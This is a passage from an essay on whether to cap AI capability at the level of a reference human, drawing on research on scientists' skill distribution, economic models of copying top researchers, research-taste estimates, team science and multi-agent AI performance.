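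The best attempt to separate ability from luck is a 2016 paper in *Science* by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, which Daniel and Todd describe. They used more than 450,000 papers published in the *Physical Review* journals from 1893 to 2010 and studied 2,887 physicists with long careers. In their model, the number of citations a paper receives within ten years is Q times p, where Q is specific to the scientist and stays the same throughout their career, and p is luck, drawn for each paper from the same distribution for everybody. The number of papers, N, also differs between scientists. Sinatra and colleagues assumed that Q, p and N are all lognormal and estimated their spreads. The table gives Daniel and Todd's figures for each, with the σ that the share formula implies.

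| Quantity | Share of the top 1% | σ | 99th percentile, times median | 99.9th percentile, times median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q, the scientist's factor | 3.1% | 0.46 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| N, papers in a career | 4.0% | 0.58 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Total citations in a career | 7.2% | 0.87 | 7.5 | 14 |
| p, luck on one paper | 8.7% | 0.97 | 9.4 | 20 |

Luck has the widest spread and outweighs everything else on a single paper, but it largely averages out over a career. The median physicist in the model writes about 28 papers. The standard deviation of luck is about 1.25 times its mean for one paper, but only about a quarter of its mean when averaged over 28. Daniel and Todd conclude that differences in Q are the main reason career citations vary so much. That doesn't fit the table very well, because expected career citations are proportional to Q times N, and N varies more than Q does.

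The physicist in Shockley's example, who wrote 26 times as many papers as the median, would be rarer than one in 100 million if σ for N is 0.58. If σ were 1.48, as in the case where the top 1 per cent produce a fifth of everything, about one physicist in 70 would write that many.

Sinatra and colleagues also found evidence that cumulative advantage isn't the whole explanation. Their data ruled out a version of the model in which all scientists have the same Q. They fitted a Q that stays constant throughout a career, and found that each of a scientist's papers was equally likely to be the most cited. If fame kept raising the citations to each new paper, later papers should do better than earlier ones. An advantage that arrives before the first paper and stays constant, such as a doctorate from a famous department, would still fit these findings. A later study found "hot streaks", short periods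 of better work that can begin at any point in a career, so Q may not be quite constant.

Q also has some predictive power. Estimates of Q from the first 6, 10 or 15 years of a career identified future Nobel laureates better than total citations did, while the number of papers did barely better than chance. Counting papers would therefore be a poor way for a developer to choose demonstrators, and might select laboratory technicians, whose names can appear on hundreds of papers. Forecasts for individuals are still rough. Among physicists with more than 70 papers, forecasts based on the first 20 were off by more than two standard deviations about 40 per cent of the time.

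Tests taken before a career begins can't reflect a scientific reputation, so they are cleaner evidence of ability. Each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition scored out of 42, is associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematics papers later and 4.5 per cent more citations. A 20-point difference corresponds to about 2.4 times the citations. Kell (2013) followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on reasoning tests before they were 13. Another study, which Daniel and Todd summarise, found that people at that level had achieved at least as much by 40 as those in the top 1 in 100 had by 50. But early success can itself help a career, since a medal helps a student get into a good department.

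Psychologists disagree about how much general mental ability matters in ordinary jobs. Two meta-analyses that corrected their data in different ways found correlations of 0.51 and 0.22 between ability and job performance, which would mean ability explains about 26 or 5 per cent of the variation. There is even less evidence about how people reach the very top. Gullich, Barth and colleagues (2025) note that decades of research on exceptional performance mainly studied young people and performers below the elite. Schools and academies that select early achievers and intensify their training are relying on evidence from those groups.

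### When star scientists die

Economists have used scientists' early deaths, which remove their skill, network and standing all at once, to estimate what they had contributed to others. In 2010 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. The dead scientists' co-authors had a lasting fall of 5 to 8 per cent in their quality-adjusted publications. The fall depended more on whether a co-author had worked on similar ideas to the scientist than on whether they had worked in the same place. So stars do contribute to their colleagues' work, and the contribution seems to be mainly intellectual. But a loss of 5 to 8 per cent per colleague is small compared with the gap in output between stars and ordinary scientists.

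In 2019 Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen studied what happened to the dead scientists' fields. The stars' collaborators published less in those fields, while people who had never worked with the stars published markedly more, drew on different earlier work, and wrote a disproportionate number of highly cited papers. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader was alive. If so, others would have done part of the star's work, and the gap between the star and everyone else overstates what the star added to science. Both studies are about the life sciences, where senior scientists run large laboratories, and the effects may be weaker in fields where people work alone.

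### What an imitator would inherit

Suppose a developer trains a model on everything a leading physicist has written and done. At best, the model learns how the physicist chooses problems, runs experiments, judges results and writes them up, which covers most of Shockley's hurdles. It does not gain the physicist's reputation, so editors and collaborators have no reason to favour it. It also does not get the physicist's grants, doctoral students or invitations, although a rich company can replace the money. It may easily persist with rejected papers, since a program can resubmit them as often as its owner likes.

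A researcher's whole career is a much better guide for choosing demonstrators than one famous paper, because the luck behind that paper doesn't transfer to the model. The model has to draw a new p for every paper, as any physicist does. On Sinatra and colleagues' figures, a paper that is more cited than 999 out of 1,000 has about 28 times the median number of citations. But Q accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation between papers (0.46² divided by 0.46² + 0.97²), so the Q of that paper's author is typically only about 1.8 times the median. A developer who picks demonstrators by their biggest successes will therefore get less than those successes suggest.

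These numbers allow a rough estimate of the effect of skill alone. If an imitator inherits only Q, a model of the best physicist in a thousand would write papers cited about four times as often as the median physicist's. If N, the number of papers, also depends entirely on skill, the spreads of Q and N combine to a σ of about 0.74, and the model's total output is about ten times the median. The true multiple is probably between these two, because N also depends on hours, funding and staff. Q may also include a lasting advantage from a good start, as well as skill. Both multiples would be larger in a comparison with all science graduates, because the physicists in this sample published for decades.

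Daniel and Todd's review made them a little less confident that predictable differences between people are extreme, but they still guess that heavy tails are common in complex work whose results can scale. They add that uncertainty about the tail should push estimates upwards. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent sure that the best researcher in a thousand is worth ten median ones, and sees a 10 per cent chance that the figure is 98. The expected value is then about 19, and more than half of it comes from the unlikely case.

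## What copies of a top scientist would be worth

Estimates of what a thousand copies of a scientist would achieve come from economic models and small surveys, because no laboratory has been able to try it. In most of these estimates, copies of the best researcher get more done than the same number of copies of the median one, though how much more depends on what the copies would run short of.

### Copying the best

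The economist Robin Hanson expected most ems (computer emulations of human brains) to be copies of a few hundred people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made a similar argument about companies copying their star employees. The best-known version is Dario Amodei's 2024 description of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Several economists have since tried to work out what such a country would do.

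Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, explain why copying a model differs from training an apprentice. A senior lawyer's instinct for a difficult case is tacit knowledge, which she can't explain, so her juniors pick it up slowly or not at all. A model's tacit knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies the weights gets all of it. Companies have long organised themselves around the shortage of experts' time, with juniors dealing with ordinary problems and sending the rest upwards. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said in 1924 that he worked fairly hard, "but on exceptions". A company with a thousand copies of its best expert could give every problem to one of the copies.

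Chatterji, who works at OpenAI and Duke University, and his colleagues also consider the extreme case in which intelligence becomes so plentiful that its price falls towards zero. Firms would then find good ideas easily but struggle to profit from them, because their competitors would find the same ideas.

### Where a manager would send a genius

In *Genius on Demand* (2025), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb divide knowledge workers into two types. Routine workers apply existing knowledge, like a paralegal who looks up precedents. Geniuses work out new answers, like a specialist who diagnoses a disease that doesn't fit the textbook. A story about John von Neumann inspired the paper. Someone asked him how far a fly travels if it shuttles between two approaching bicycles until they meet. He answered so fast that the questioner assumed he knew the shortcut, but he said he had summed the infinite series.

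In the model, questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, and people know the answer to only one of them, at the midpoint. Neighbouring questions have similar answers, but the answers drift at random along the line. A guess based on the known answer therefore has an expected squared error equal to d, the distance between the two questions. Someone who acts on a guess gains 1 minus the squared error divided by q, and someone who does nothing gains 0. A small q means that precision matters a lot. On average, a routine worker's answer is worth

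V_R = 1 − d/q

so at any distance beyond q it is better not to answer. Agrawal and colleagues assume that q is less than a half, which leaves some questions that no routine worker should attempt. A genius always finds the exact answer, but the cost of finding it rises with the square of the distance, so a genius's answer is worth

V_G = 1 − ηd²

where η measures how hard it is to create new knowledge.

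Geniuses are scarce, so a manager should send them where they add most, meaning where V_G − V_R is largest. The table shows an example with q = 0.25 and η = 2, except in the last column, which is for an AI genius that costs twice as much as a human one (η = 4).

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | Gain from sending the human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
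| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The manager should send the first geniuses to questions at distance 0.25, where routine workers stop being useful, rather than to the hardest questions. As more geniuses become available, the manager spreads them in both directions from there, reaching the easy questions next to the known answer last. If new knowledge is costly enough (η above 1/(2q²), which is 8 in this example), the first geniuses should go to questions slightly inside the routine workers' range.

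Agrawal and colleagues then add an unlimited supply of AI geniuses that are no more efficient than human ones. The human advantage over the AI is (η_AI − η)d², which grows with distance, so human geniuses move to the most distant questions and the AI takes the nearer ones. At first the routine workers keep their questions, because organisations are slow to change. Once the manager can reassign everyone, the AI replaces all the routine workers unless η_AI exceeds 1/q².

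They describe this as happening when the AI is nearly as efficient as a human genius, but their condition compares the AI only with routine workers and doesn't include the human genius's cost. It is also easy to meet. Because q is less than a half, 1/q² is always more than 4, and any AI that can usefully answer every question on the line has an η_AI of 4 or less. Any such AI therefore displaces every routine worker. In the example, some routine workers would avoid displacement only if the AI's cost were more than eight times the human genius's.

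We can compare reference humans in the example by adding up the value of all the answers. Routine workers alone produce a total of 0.25. Adding unlimited AI geniuses raises the total to 0.67 at η = 4 and to 0.83 at η = 2, which is 3.3 times what routine workers produce alone. About 60 per cent of the gain at η = 2 comes from questions that nobody could answer before. Unlimited copies of a routine worker would add nothing, because the model starts with enough routine workers to answer every question they can. Copies might be cheaper, but the model does not include wages.

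These multiples depend on strong assumptions. In the model, everyone is either a routine worker or a genius, although real scientists' output varies continuously. No question is worth more than 1, so a great discovery counts for no more than a correct diagnosis. A genius's answer also helps only with the question that prompted it. In real science, ordinary researchers can build on new answers, which would make geniuses worth more than they are in the model and also give routine workers more to do.

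### Running out of problems

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, the published comment on this paper, Garicano (2025) asks what would still be scarce once genius no longer was. In his version, solving a problem is worth 1, and an agent with knowledge z solves a fraction z of the problems it meets. Who earns money depends on the AI's autonomy, meaning whether it can handle a problem without any human action, and on whether there are more problems than the available computers can attempt.

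If there are more problems than computing power, a copy earns z_AI, the amount it would produce working alone. People keep their jobs because they save scarce computing power by solving problems themselves or handling those the AI can't. If there is more computing power than problems and the AI is autonomous, some computers stand idle and an extra copy earns nothing. The income goes to whoever owns the problems, and people who know less than the AI lose their jobs. If the AI is not autonomous, each problem still needs a person, so all the income goes to people.

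Garicano's example of the last case is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 a model had beaten radiologists on some benchmarks. But by 2025 demand for radiologists and their pay were at record highs. Real scans vary more than test scans, and hospitals want a person to be responsible for the result.

Problems also cost money to create, because somebody has to turn a vague need into a task that a copy can attempt, supply the data and check the result. Garicano calls this the packaging cost, C. If C is less than z_AI, businesses keep creating tasks until computing power is scarce again, and a copy earns z_AI − C. Otherwise, they stop creating tasks.

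Choosing a more capable reference human can determine whether the copies are worth running at all. Suppose a solved research problem is worth 1 and packaging a problem costs 0.6. Copies of a researcher who solves half of the problems would not cover that cost, so nobody would package new problems for them. Once the existing problems ran out, more copies would earn nothing. Copies of a researcher who solves 95 per cent would earn 0.35 per problem. If packaging cost 0.1, copies of the weaker researcher would earn 0.4 per problem and copies of the stronger one 0.85, only about twice as much. Much of the packaging cost in research is checking whether a result is right, and a developer who lowers that cost makes weaker copies more worthwhile.

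### Estimating research taste

Neither model includes a measurement of how much better the best researchers are. The AI Futures Project has an estimate for research taste, which it uses in its AI Futures Model. That model replaced the forecasts behind *AI 2027* in December 2025. In it, the pace of software research is a project's research taste multiplied by the rate at which the project can run experiments.

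The model treats research taste as lognormal, with the median researcher at 1 and the 99.9th percentile at 3.70. By the conversion in the previous section, σ is ln 3.70 divided by 3.09, or about 0.42, so a researcher at the 99th percentile has 2.7 times the median taste. This σ is close to the 0.46 for Q, the factor that Sinatra and colleagues found in physicists' citations. That may be a coincidence, since the first number is a guess about researchers at AI companies and the second comes from papers by physicists with long careers.

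For the older forecast, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as the best person there, rather than as good as the median. The median of the eight answers, collected between November 2024 and March 2025, was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the answers. Choosing better experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, and if the parts multiply, everything else accounts for a further factor of 1.9.

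The same forecast also gives a figure of 2.5 times, which is not a survey answer. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a company with today's mixture of people is already halfway between all-median and all-best. Halfway along a multiplier is its square root, and √6.25 is 2.5. Their 90 per cent range for this figure is 1.25 to 5.

The new model instead takes the company's taste to be the mean taste of its researchers, which with σ = 0.42 is only 9 per cent above the median. Replacing the staff with researchers at the 99.9th percentile would therefore multiply taste by about 3.4. If today's staff were already halfway to the top, as in the older forecast, the gain would be a factor of √3.70, or about 1.9. The two estimates differ in how much they assume the best people already steer everyone else's work. A researcher who questioned the model's builders thought that the top 0.3 per cent must contribute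 more than their share of the mean, because they set research directions. One of the builders agreed that another way of combining people's taste might be better, and said the team hadn't got round to it. If the critic is right, a company that already listens to its best researchers would gain less from copying them than the new model estimates.

The critic also doubted the model's extrapolation. AI taste in the model rises along the same curve as human taste, so a system nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times (3.7³) as good. He had no idea whether that was true. The builder replied that the model includes limits that slow the growth, and that the curve fits well around the human range. In a survey of 12 people, each standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher added about as much taste as each one between the median and the top,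 as a lognormal distribution predicts, but the builder said to take the survey "with a huge grain of salt".

Someone setting a human ceiling can ignore nine standard deviations, but should be wary of the model well before that. In the model, the best researcher in a million is 4.75 standard deviations above the median and has 7.5 times the median researcher's taste, which no survey of a few colleagues could confirm. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that an AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the top humans. They have no data for this, only the observation that returns don't seem to diminish sharply at the top of the human range. If they are right, capping an AI at the best human's level gives up much more than lowering the cap from there to the median would.

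### A thousand times the coding labour

We can use the model to compare copying more people with copying better ones. Suppose a company gets 1,000 times as much coding labour from its copies but no more computers for experiments. Because programmers working in parallel get in each other's way, the model raises the amount of labour to a power of about 0.5. The effective increase is then 1,000^0.5, or 31.6 times.

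The model combines labour with experiment compute, the computing power available for experiments, in a formula that economists use when two inputs can only partly replace each other:

X = (αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here X is the rate of running experiments, C is compute, L is effective labour and α is the weight on compute. The builders' median estimate of ρ is −0.155, and the negative sign means that a shortage of one input holds back the other. We set C to 1, because compute hasn't changed, and α to 0.5 for illustration. Then

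- 31.6^(−0.155) = 0.585
- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.585 = 0.793
- 0.793^(1/−0.155) = 4.5

So with a thousand times the coding labour, the company runs experiments only about 4.5 times as fast. If it also raises its research taste from the median to the 99.9th percentile, progress speeds up by another factor of 3.7, to about 17 times the original rate.

To get the same 17-fold gain with median taste, the company would need about seven million times its original coding labour instead of a thousand times. It could instead keep the thousandfold labour and buy more experiment compute, but it would need about 30 times as much because compute also has diminishing returns in the model (an exponent of 0.65). Improving taste would take far fewer resources if a developer can do it by choosing different demonstrators.

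The weight α matters a great deal. The builders' 90 per cent range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times, and an even weighting implies about 88. A thousandfold increase in labour speeds up experiments by only 1.3 times at the low end of that range and by 5.5 times at the high end. Taste contributes a factor of 3.7 in both cases, which no number of median copies could match at the low end.

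A March 2024 survey of five current or former AI company employees gives some support to the 4.5 figure. They considered a company with 30 copies of each person, each working 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labour. On average, they estimated that AI progress would be about 5 times the current pace. But their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20, and the question covered all AI progress rather than software alone.

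Kokotajlo and Lifland also suggest a reason to discount the 3.7, which is that copies of one person share that person's blind spots. They make what they call a wild guess that this would multiply the pace of research by between 0.28 and 0.95. The middle of that range is about a half, which would reduce their 2.5 times to a gain of only about 30 per cent from replacing copies of the whole staff with copies of the best member. A developer who copied a few dozen excellent and different researchers would avoid much of this loss, although the way copies work together is a separate problem.

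### What the copies would wait for

Even excellent copies would spend a lot of time waiting. A copy of the best cell biologist in the world, for example, would still have to wait for cells to grow. Chatterji and colleagues summarise Amodei's own list of things that could limit his geniuses as the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some problems, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics.

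In AI research, the main delay is waiting for computers. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 0.6 times their current speed. They lowered this to 0.4 for researchers at the largest companies, whose work needs more compute. In an informal Twitter poll of 185 people, the typical answer for ten times as much compute was somewhat under twice the speed. Compute matters, but if speed depended on it alone, the answers would have been 0.1 and 10.

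Running the copies also takes computing power, and one sceptic pointed out that this leaves less for experiments. It might then be cheaper to let ordinary human engineers do some of the work. Another commenter doubted that the shortage is so severe, since a company with growing revenue could move computing power from its customers to its researchers.

These objections weaken the case for running more copies much more than the case for copying better researchers. If experiments are scarce, each should be chosen well, which takes research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland likewise expect progress to slow sharply without better experiment selection. A developer who accepts the bottleneck objection therefore has a reason, at least on grounds of usefulness, to prefer a few copies of an excellent researcher.

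Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of the value of AI will come from automating work across the economy rather than from research. If so, a top scientist is the wrong person to copy, and a system at the level of the median worker in thousands of jobs would bring most of the benefit. Chatterji and colleagues give one reason why automating research alone might achieve less than hoped. As AI makes some tasks very productive, the tasks it can't do limit total output. A thousand excellent drug designs are worth little if hospitals can run only ten trials a year.

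Forecasters have also been cautious about large speed-ups. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, asked about the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that this growth would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of prediction, gave 8 per cent. These forecasts date from August 2025 and concern AI in general, with no ceiling on capability, so they are little help in deciding whose skills to copy. But most of these forecasters thought even a threefold speed-up was unlikely, and the worked example has a speed-up of 17 times.

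### Whose taste to copy

To copy the researcher with the best taste, a developer first has to find that person. Baig, Joren and Benton show how hard this is in *TASTE*, a benchmark from Anthropic and its research fellowship. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 AI safety research proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

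Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Among judgements that a researcher was strongly confident in after discussion, agreement rose to 68 per cent. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, each of which one such researcher had scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77 per cent of the time.

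Mistakes, such as misreading a proposal, caused 17 per cent of the disagreements. Different expectations, for instance about whether a technique would work in new situations, caused 23 per cent, and giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success caused another 21 per cent. A copy would inherit its demonstrator's expectations and weights, so two developers who each copied a different respected safety researcher could get systems that chose very different experiments.

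The study is small, and the researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field, so it can't show whether the best people agree more. Agreement also doesn't show that anybody was right, because nobody carried out the proposals. The study does show that a developer can't find the person with the best taste just by asking a few colleagues to judge each other's ideas.

Current models also struggle with this test. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60 per cent of pairs, and the rest did no better than chance, within the margin of error. Swapping the order of the two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. If a copy learned a scientist's coding but not her taste, the developer in the worked example would get the factor of 4.5 but not the factor of 3.7.

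Kokotajlo and Lifland cite salary differences as one reason to think that top researchers are much better than the median, but companies may be paying for more than research ability. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, notes that the highest-paid researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and that many of them manage teams. Epoch AI also found no good way to measure a researcher's quality, since existing tests use small, isolated tasks instead of projects with millions of lines of code.

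Research taste may also become outdated. One commenter on the AI Futures Model describes taste as a set of rules of thumb that researchers learn by running experiments, and that lose value as the field moves on to problems where they no longer work. A copy made from a scientist's work up to 2026 would have her taste as of 2026. By 2036 she would have learned from ten more years of experiments, and the copy would have fallen behind her unless the developer let it learn from experiments of its own.

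## When the reference is a team

A ceiling at the level of the best scientist leaves out much of modern science, because groups now produce most of it. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Even in mathematics, which needs no laboratory, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19 to 57 per cent. Team papers in science and engineering received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. That is still fewer citations per author, so teams don't seem to save labour, but they do seem to reach results that people working alone seldom reach. In the 1950s the most cited papers tended to have one author, but by 2000 a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to pass 1,000 citations.

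### Why researchers need each other

Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* that as a field's knowledge grows, each newcomer must either study for longer or learn a smaller part of it, because people are born knowing almost nothing and learn at a limited rate. His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. According to an account Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did. A system held to Hoff's level could have had the idea but not built the chip.

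Jones models this by placing the knowledge behind a field around a circle. Someone who learns a fraction b of the circle in a field of depth D learns a total of b × D. People choose their field partly by what it pays, and in the model this leads them to learn the same total amount whichever field they enter. In a field three times as deep, each person therefore covers a third as much of the circle, and covering all of it takes three times as many people.

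American patents from 1975 to 1999 fit this fairly well. In 31 of 36 technical categories, inventors were about 29 when they got their first patent, which suggests similar amounts of training. Team size varied much more, from 1.41 inventors per patent for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs, and the overall average rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors who worked alone also switched technical field between patents less often over time, which Jones reads as a 6 per cent rise in specialisation every ten years. The ages are less certain than the other figures because Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up.

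Very little of this burden falls on an AI model. Training gives every copy the same knowledge at once, and a large model's training text covers every field. One copy might therefore know everything that Hoff, Mazor and Faggin knew between them, like the composite person discussed earlier. But because the copies are identical, a thousand of them know no more than one. They can add labour and speed and check each other's work, but they lack a human team's main advantage, which is that its members know different things, unless the developer trains separate models on different demonstrators.

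### Large teams do different work

Adding people also changes what a group produces. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They wanted to separate work that opens a new direction from work that extends an old one, so they looked at what later papers cite. Some cite the new paper and none of the papers it built on (i), some cite both (j), and some cite only the older papers (k). The disruption score is

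D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

where each n is the number of later papers of that type. If 60 later papers cite only the new one, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, D is 0.4. A score of 1 means that the paper has completely replaced its sources, and −1 means that nobody cites it without them. Papers that won Nobel prizes averaged 0.10, which is in the top 2 per cent.

The disruption score fell with each added team member. The share of papers among the 5 per cent most disruptive was 8.6 per cent for single authors and 1.4 per cent for teams of ten. But ten-person teams were 50 per cent more likely than the baseline to write a paper in the top 5 per cent by citations, while solo authors did about as well on that measure as teams of five. Large teams mostly built on recent, popular work, while small teams drew on older, less popular ideas.

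Wu and colleagues still found that originality declined as teams grew when they compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes, which suggests that the decline isn't just due to less original people joining large teams. The pattern also held in about 90 per cent of disciplines. The exceptions were engineering and computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences and the database covers only journals. The evidence is therefore weakest for computer science, the field that AI developers would most like to automate.

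The finding suggests that a large group of copies may be better at finishing existing lines of research than at starting new ones. This is a guess, because large human teams have reasons for caution that copies might not share, such as needing a steady flow of grants.

### What sets a team's level

If the reference is a team, the developer has to know how the members' abilities combine. *Team Performance* (Bradley and Aguinis, 2022) uses the psychologist Ivan Steiner's 1972 classification of group tasks, which is based on this. On an additive task, such as packing boxes, the team's output is the sum of its members' outputs. A disjunctive task depends on the best member, as when one person in a quiz team knows the answer. A conjunctive task depends on the worst member, as when a climbing party moves at the pace of its slowest climber. On a complementary task, the result depends on how the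 members work together.

How much copies can add depends greatly on the type of task. Suppose a copy has a 1 per cent chance of solving a certain kind of problem, and a solution is easy to recognise. If the attempts are independent, a thousand copies will almost certainly solve any given problem of this kind, since the chance that all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems. If the 1 per cent is an average of 2 per cent on half the problems and zero on the rest, a thousand copies will solve only half of them, and a million copies would do no better.

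On a conjunctive task, copies help mostly by checking. A copy that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. If a second copy catches nine out of ten mistakes, the figure rises to 90 per cent. Neither copy has become more capable, so testing one copy on single steps would not show the improvement.

Research papers seem to be closer to the conjunctive type than one might expect. In *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) used 24 million papers and 3.9 million patents to calculate a citation index for each person that accounts for their co-authors. Teams did much better than people working alone, but a team's impact depended more on its less cited members and was typically near the harmonic mean of the members' indices. For two people with indices of 10 and 2,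 the ordinary average is 6 and the harmonic mean is 2 / (1/10 + 1/2), or about 3.3.

This matters for copies because they can always work with an equal, which a top scientist usually can't find. The best physicist in a thousand has a Q (the personal factor in citations, from the study of physicists' careers) about 4.1 times the median. If Q combined as Ahmadpoor and Jones's index does, she and a median colleague would work at a level of about 1.6, and two copies of her would work at 4.1. The gain from copying the best would then be larger for teams than the individual figures suggest. The harmonic mean may exaggerate how much a weak partner lowers a team's level, though, since eminent scientists may keep their most promising projects for their most eminent colleagues.

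### Is there such a thing as a group's intelligence?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor, called c, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in the first study and 44 per cent in the second, more than twice as much as the next factor.

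The c score also predicted how well groups did on a further task that was not used to calculate it. In the first study this was a game of draughts against a computer, and the correlation was 0.52. The members' own intelligence was a much weaker predictor. Over both studies, c correlated only 0.15 with the average intelligence of the members and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. The c score was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41).

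If the same were true of copies, a developer could raise a group's level a good deal by changing only who speaks when, and could rate a whole arrangement of copies with a single short test. But the first study had only 40 groups, so its correlation of 0.27 between c and the cleverest member's score is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to above 0.5. The correlation between c and the group's score was also 0.86 for a pattern-reasoning test and 0.80 for typing, but only 0.38 for brainstorming, which is probably the task closest to research.

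Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, argued that there was not yet enough evidence to conclude that the factor exists. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, and the dispute has continued since. When setting a ceiling, it is safer to assume that there is no general group ability and to measure a group of copies on the tasks that the ceiling covers. Most of this research used groups of two to six people who worked together for an hour or two, so it is weak evidence about thousands of copies working together for a month.

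### Choosing among teams

Teams differ from each other a great deal, as individuals do, so "a team of five" is no more precise than "a person". Bradley and Aguinis collected 274 sets of results covering 200,825 teams, from cycling squads to firefighters, and only 11 per cent of the sets followed a normal curve. The curve that most often fitted the others was a power law with an exponential cutoff, in which the number of teams with performance x is proportional to

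x^(−α) · e^(−λx)

The power law alone would allow very large gaps between the best teams, but the exponential term shrinks the tail. With the values used to draw the curve (α = 1.5 and λ = 0.37), teams that perform at 10 are 0.1 per cent as common as teams that perform at 1. Without the exponential term, they would be 3 per cent as common. Star teams are therefore more common than a normal curve predicts, but the gaps between them are limited, perhaps because teams improve more slowly once they are good.

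The sample is an odd one for studying research. About 68 per cent of the teams are editorial teams of academic journals, judged by how often papers cite the journal, and another 23 per cent are pub quiz teams. The shape of the curve is therefore better established than any number taken from it. Bradley and Aguinis also found that the spread between teams was wider in settings where one member makes the decisions and where membership changes often. Both conditions hold in a common AI arrangement, where a lead copy creates helpers for one task and shuts them down afterwards.

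### Groups of copies against single copies

Groups of copies can now be very large. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents, meaning copies that carry out tasks with little supervision, had run at once on one of its internal platforms. If each worked nonstop at a person's pace, they would put in as many hours as 126,000 people on a 40-hour week. They were presumably not one team, since many must have been doing unrelated jobs, but a ceiling on each agent's capability would not stop their operator from making them one.

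In 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead copy of its Claude Opus 4 model, with several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers, did 90.2 per cent better than a single copy of Opus 4 on Anthropic's own set of research questions. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index. The group divided up the companies and found the answers, whereas the single copy searched for them one after another and failed. The lead was the same model as the single copy and the helpers were a weaker one, so a ceiling on each copy at the level of Opus 4 would have allowed the group.

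Much of that gain may come from doing more work. Anthropic estimates that a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many tokens (fragments of words a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat, and a single agent about four times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in scores. Anthropic was also testing its own product on its own questions, which were easy to divide among agents.

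Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a fairer comparison by giving groups and single agents the same tools and token budget. On financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, a group with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than one agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the last, every type of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent. Agents that worked separately and never checked each other multiplied errors about 17 times, compared with about 4 times for groups with a coordinator. Using a group also helped little, or hurt performance, once a single agent could score more than about 45 per cent.

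So a group may do far better than its members on one task and worse than them on the next, and nobody can work out the group's level from its members' levels. These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may be better at dividing work or may gain less from working in a group.

### Naming the unit

A definition of the ceiling therefore has to say what it applies to, and there are three obvious candidates.

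One copy is the easiest unit to test, and most people have it in mind when they compare a model with a person. But a ceiling on one copy is also the easiest to get around by running many copies, as in Leahy's example of a thousand von Neumanns. The test with Opus and Sonnet suggests that most of the copies could even be below the ceiling.

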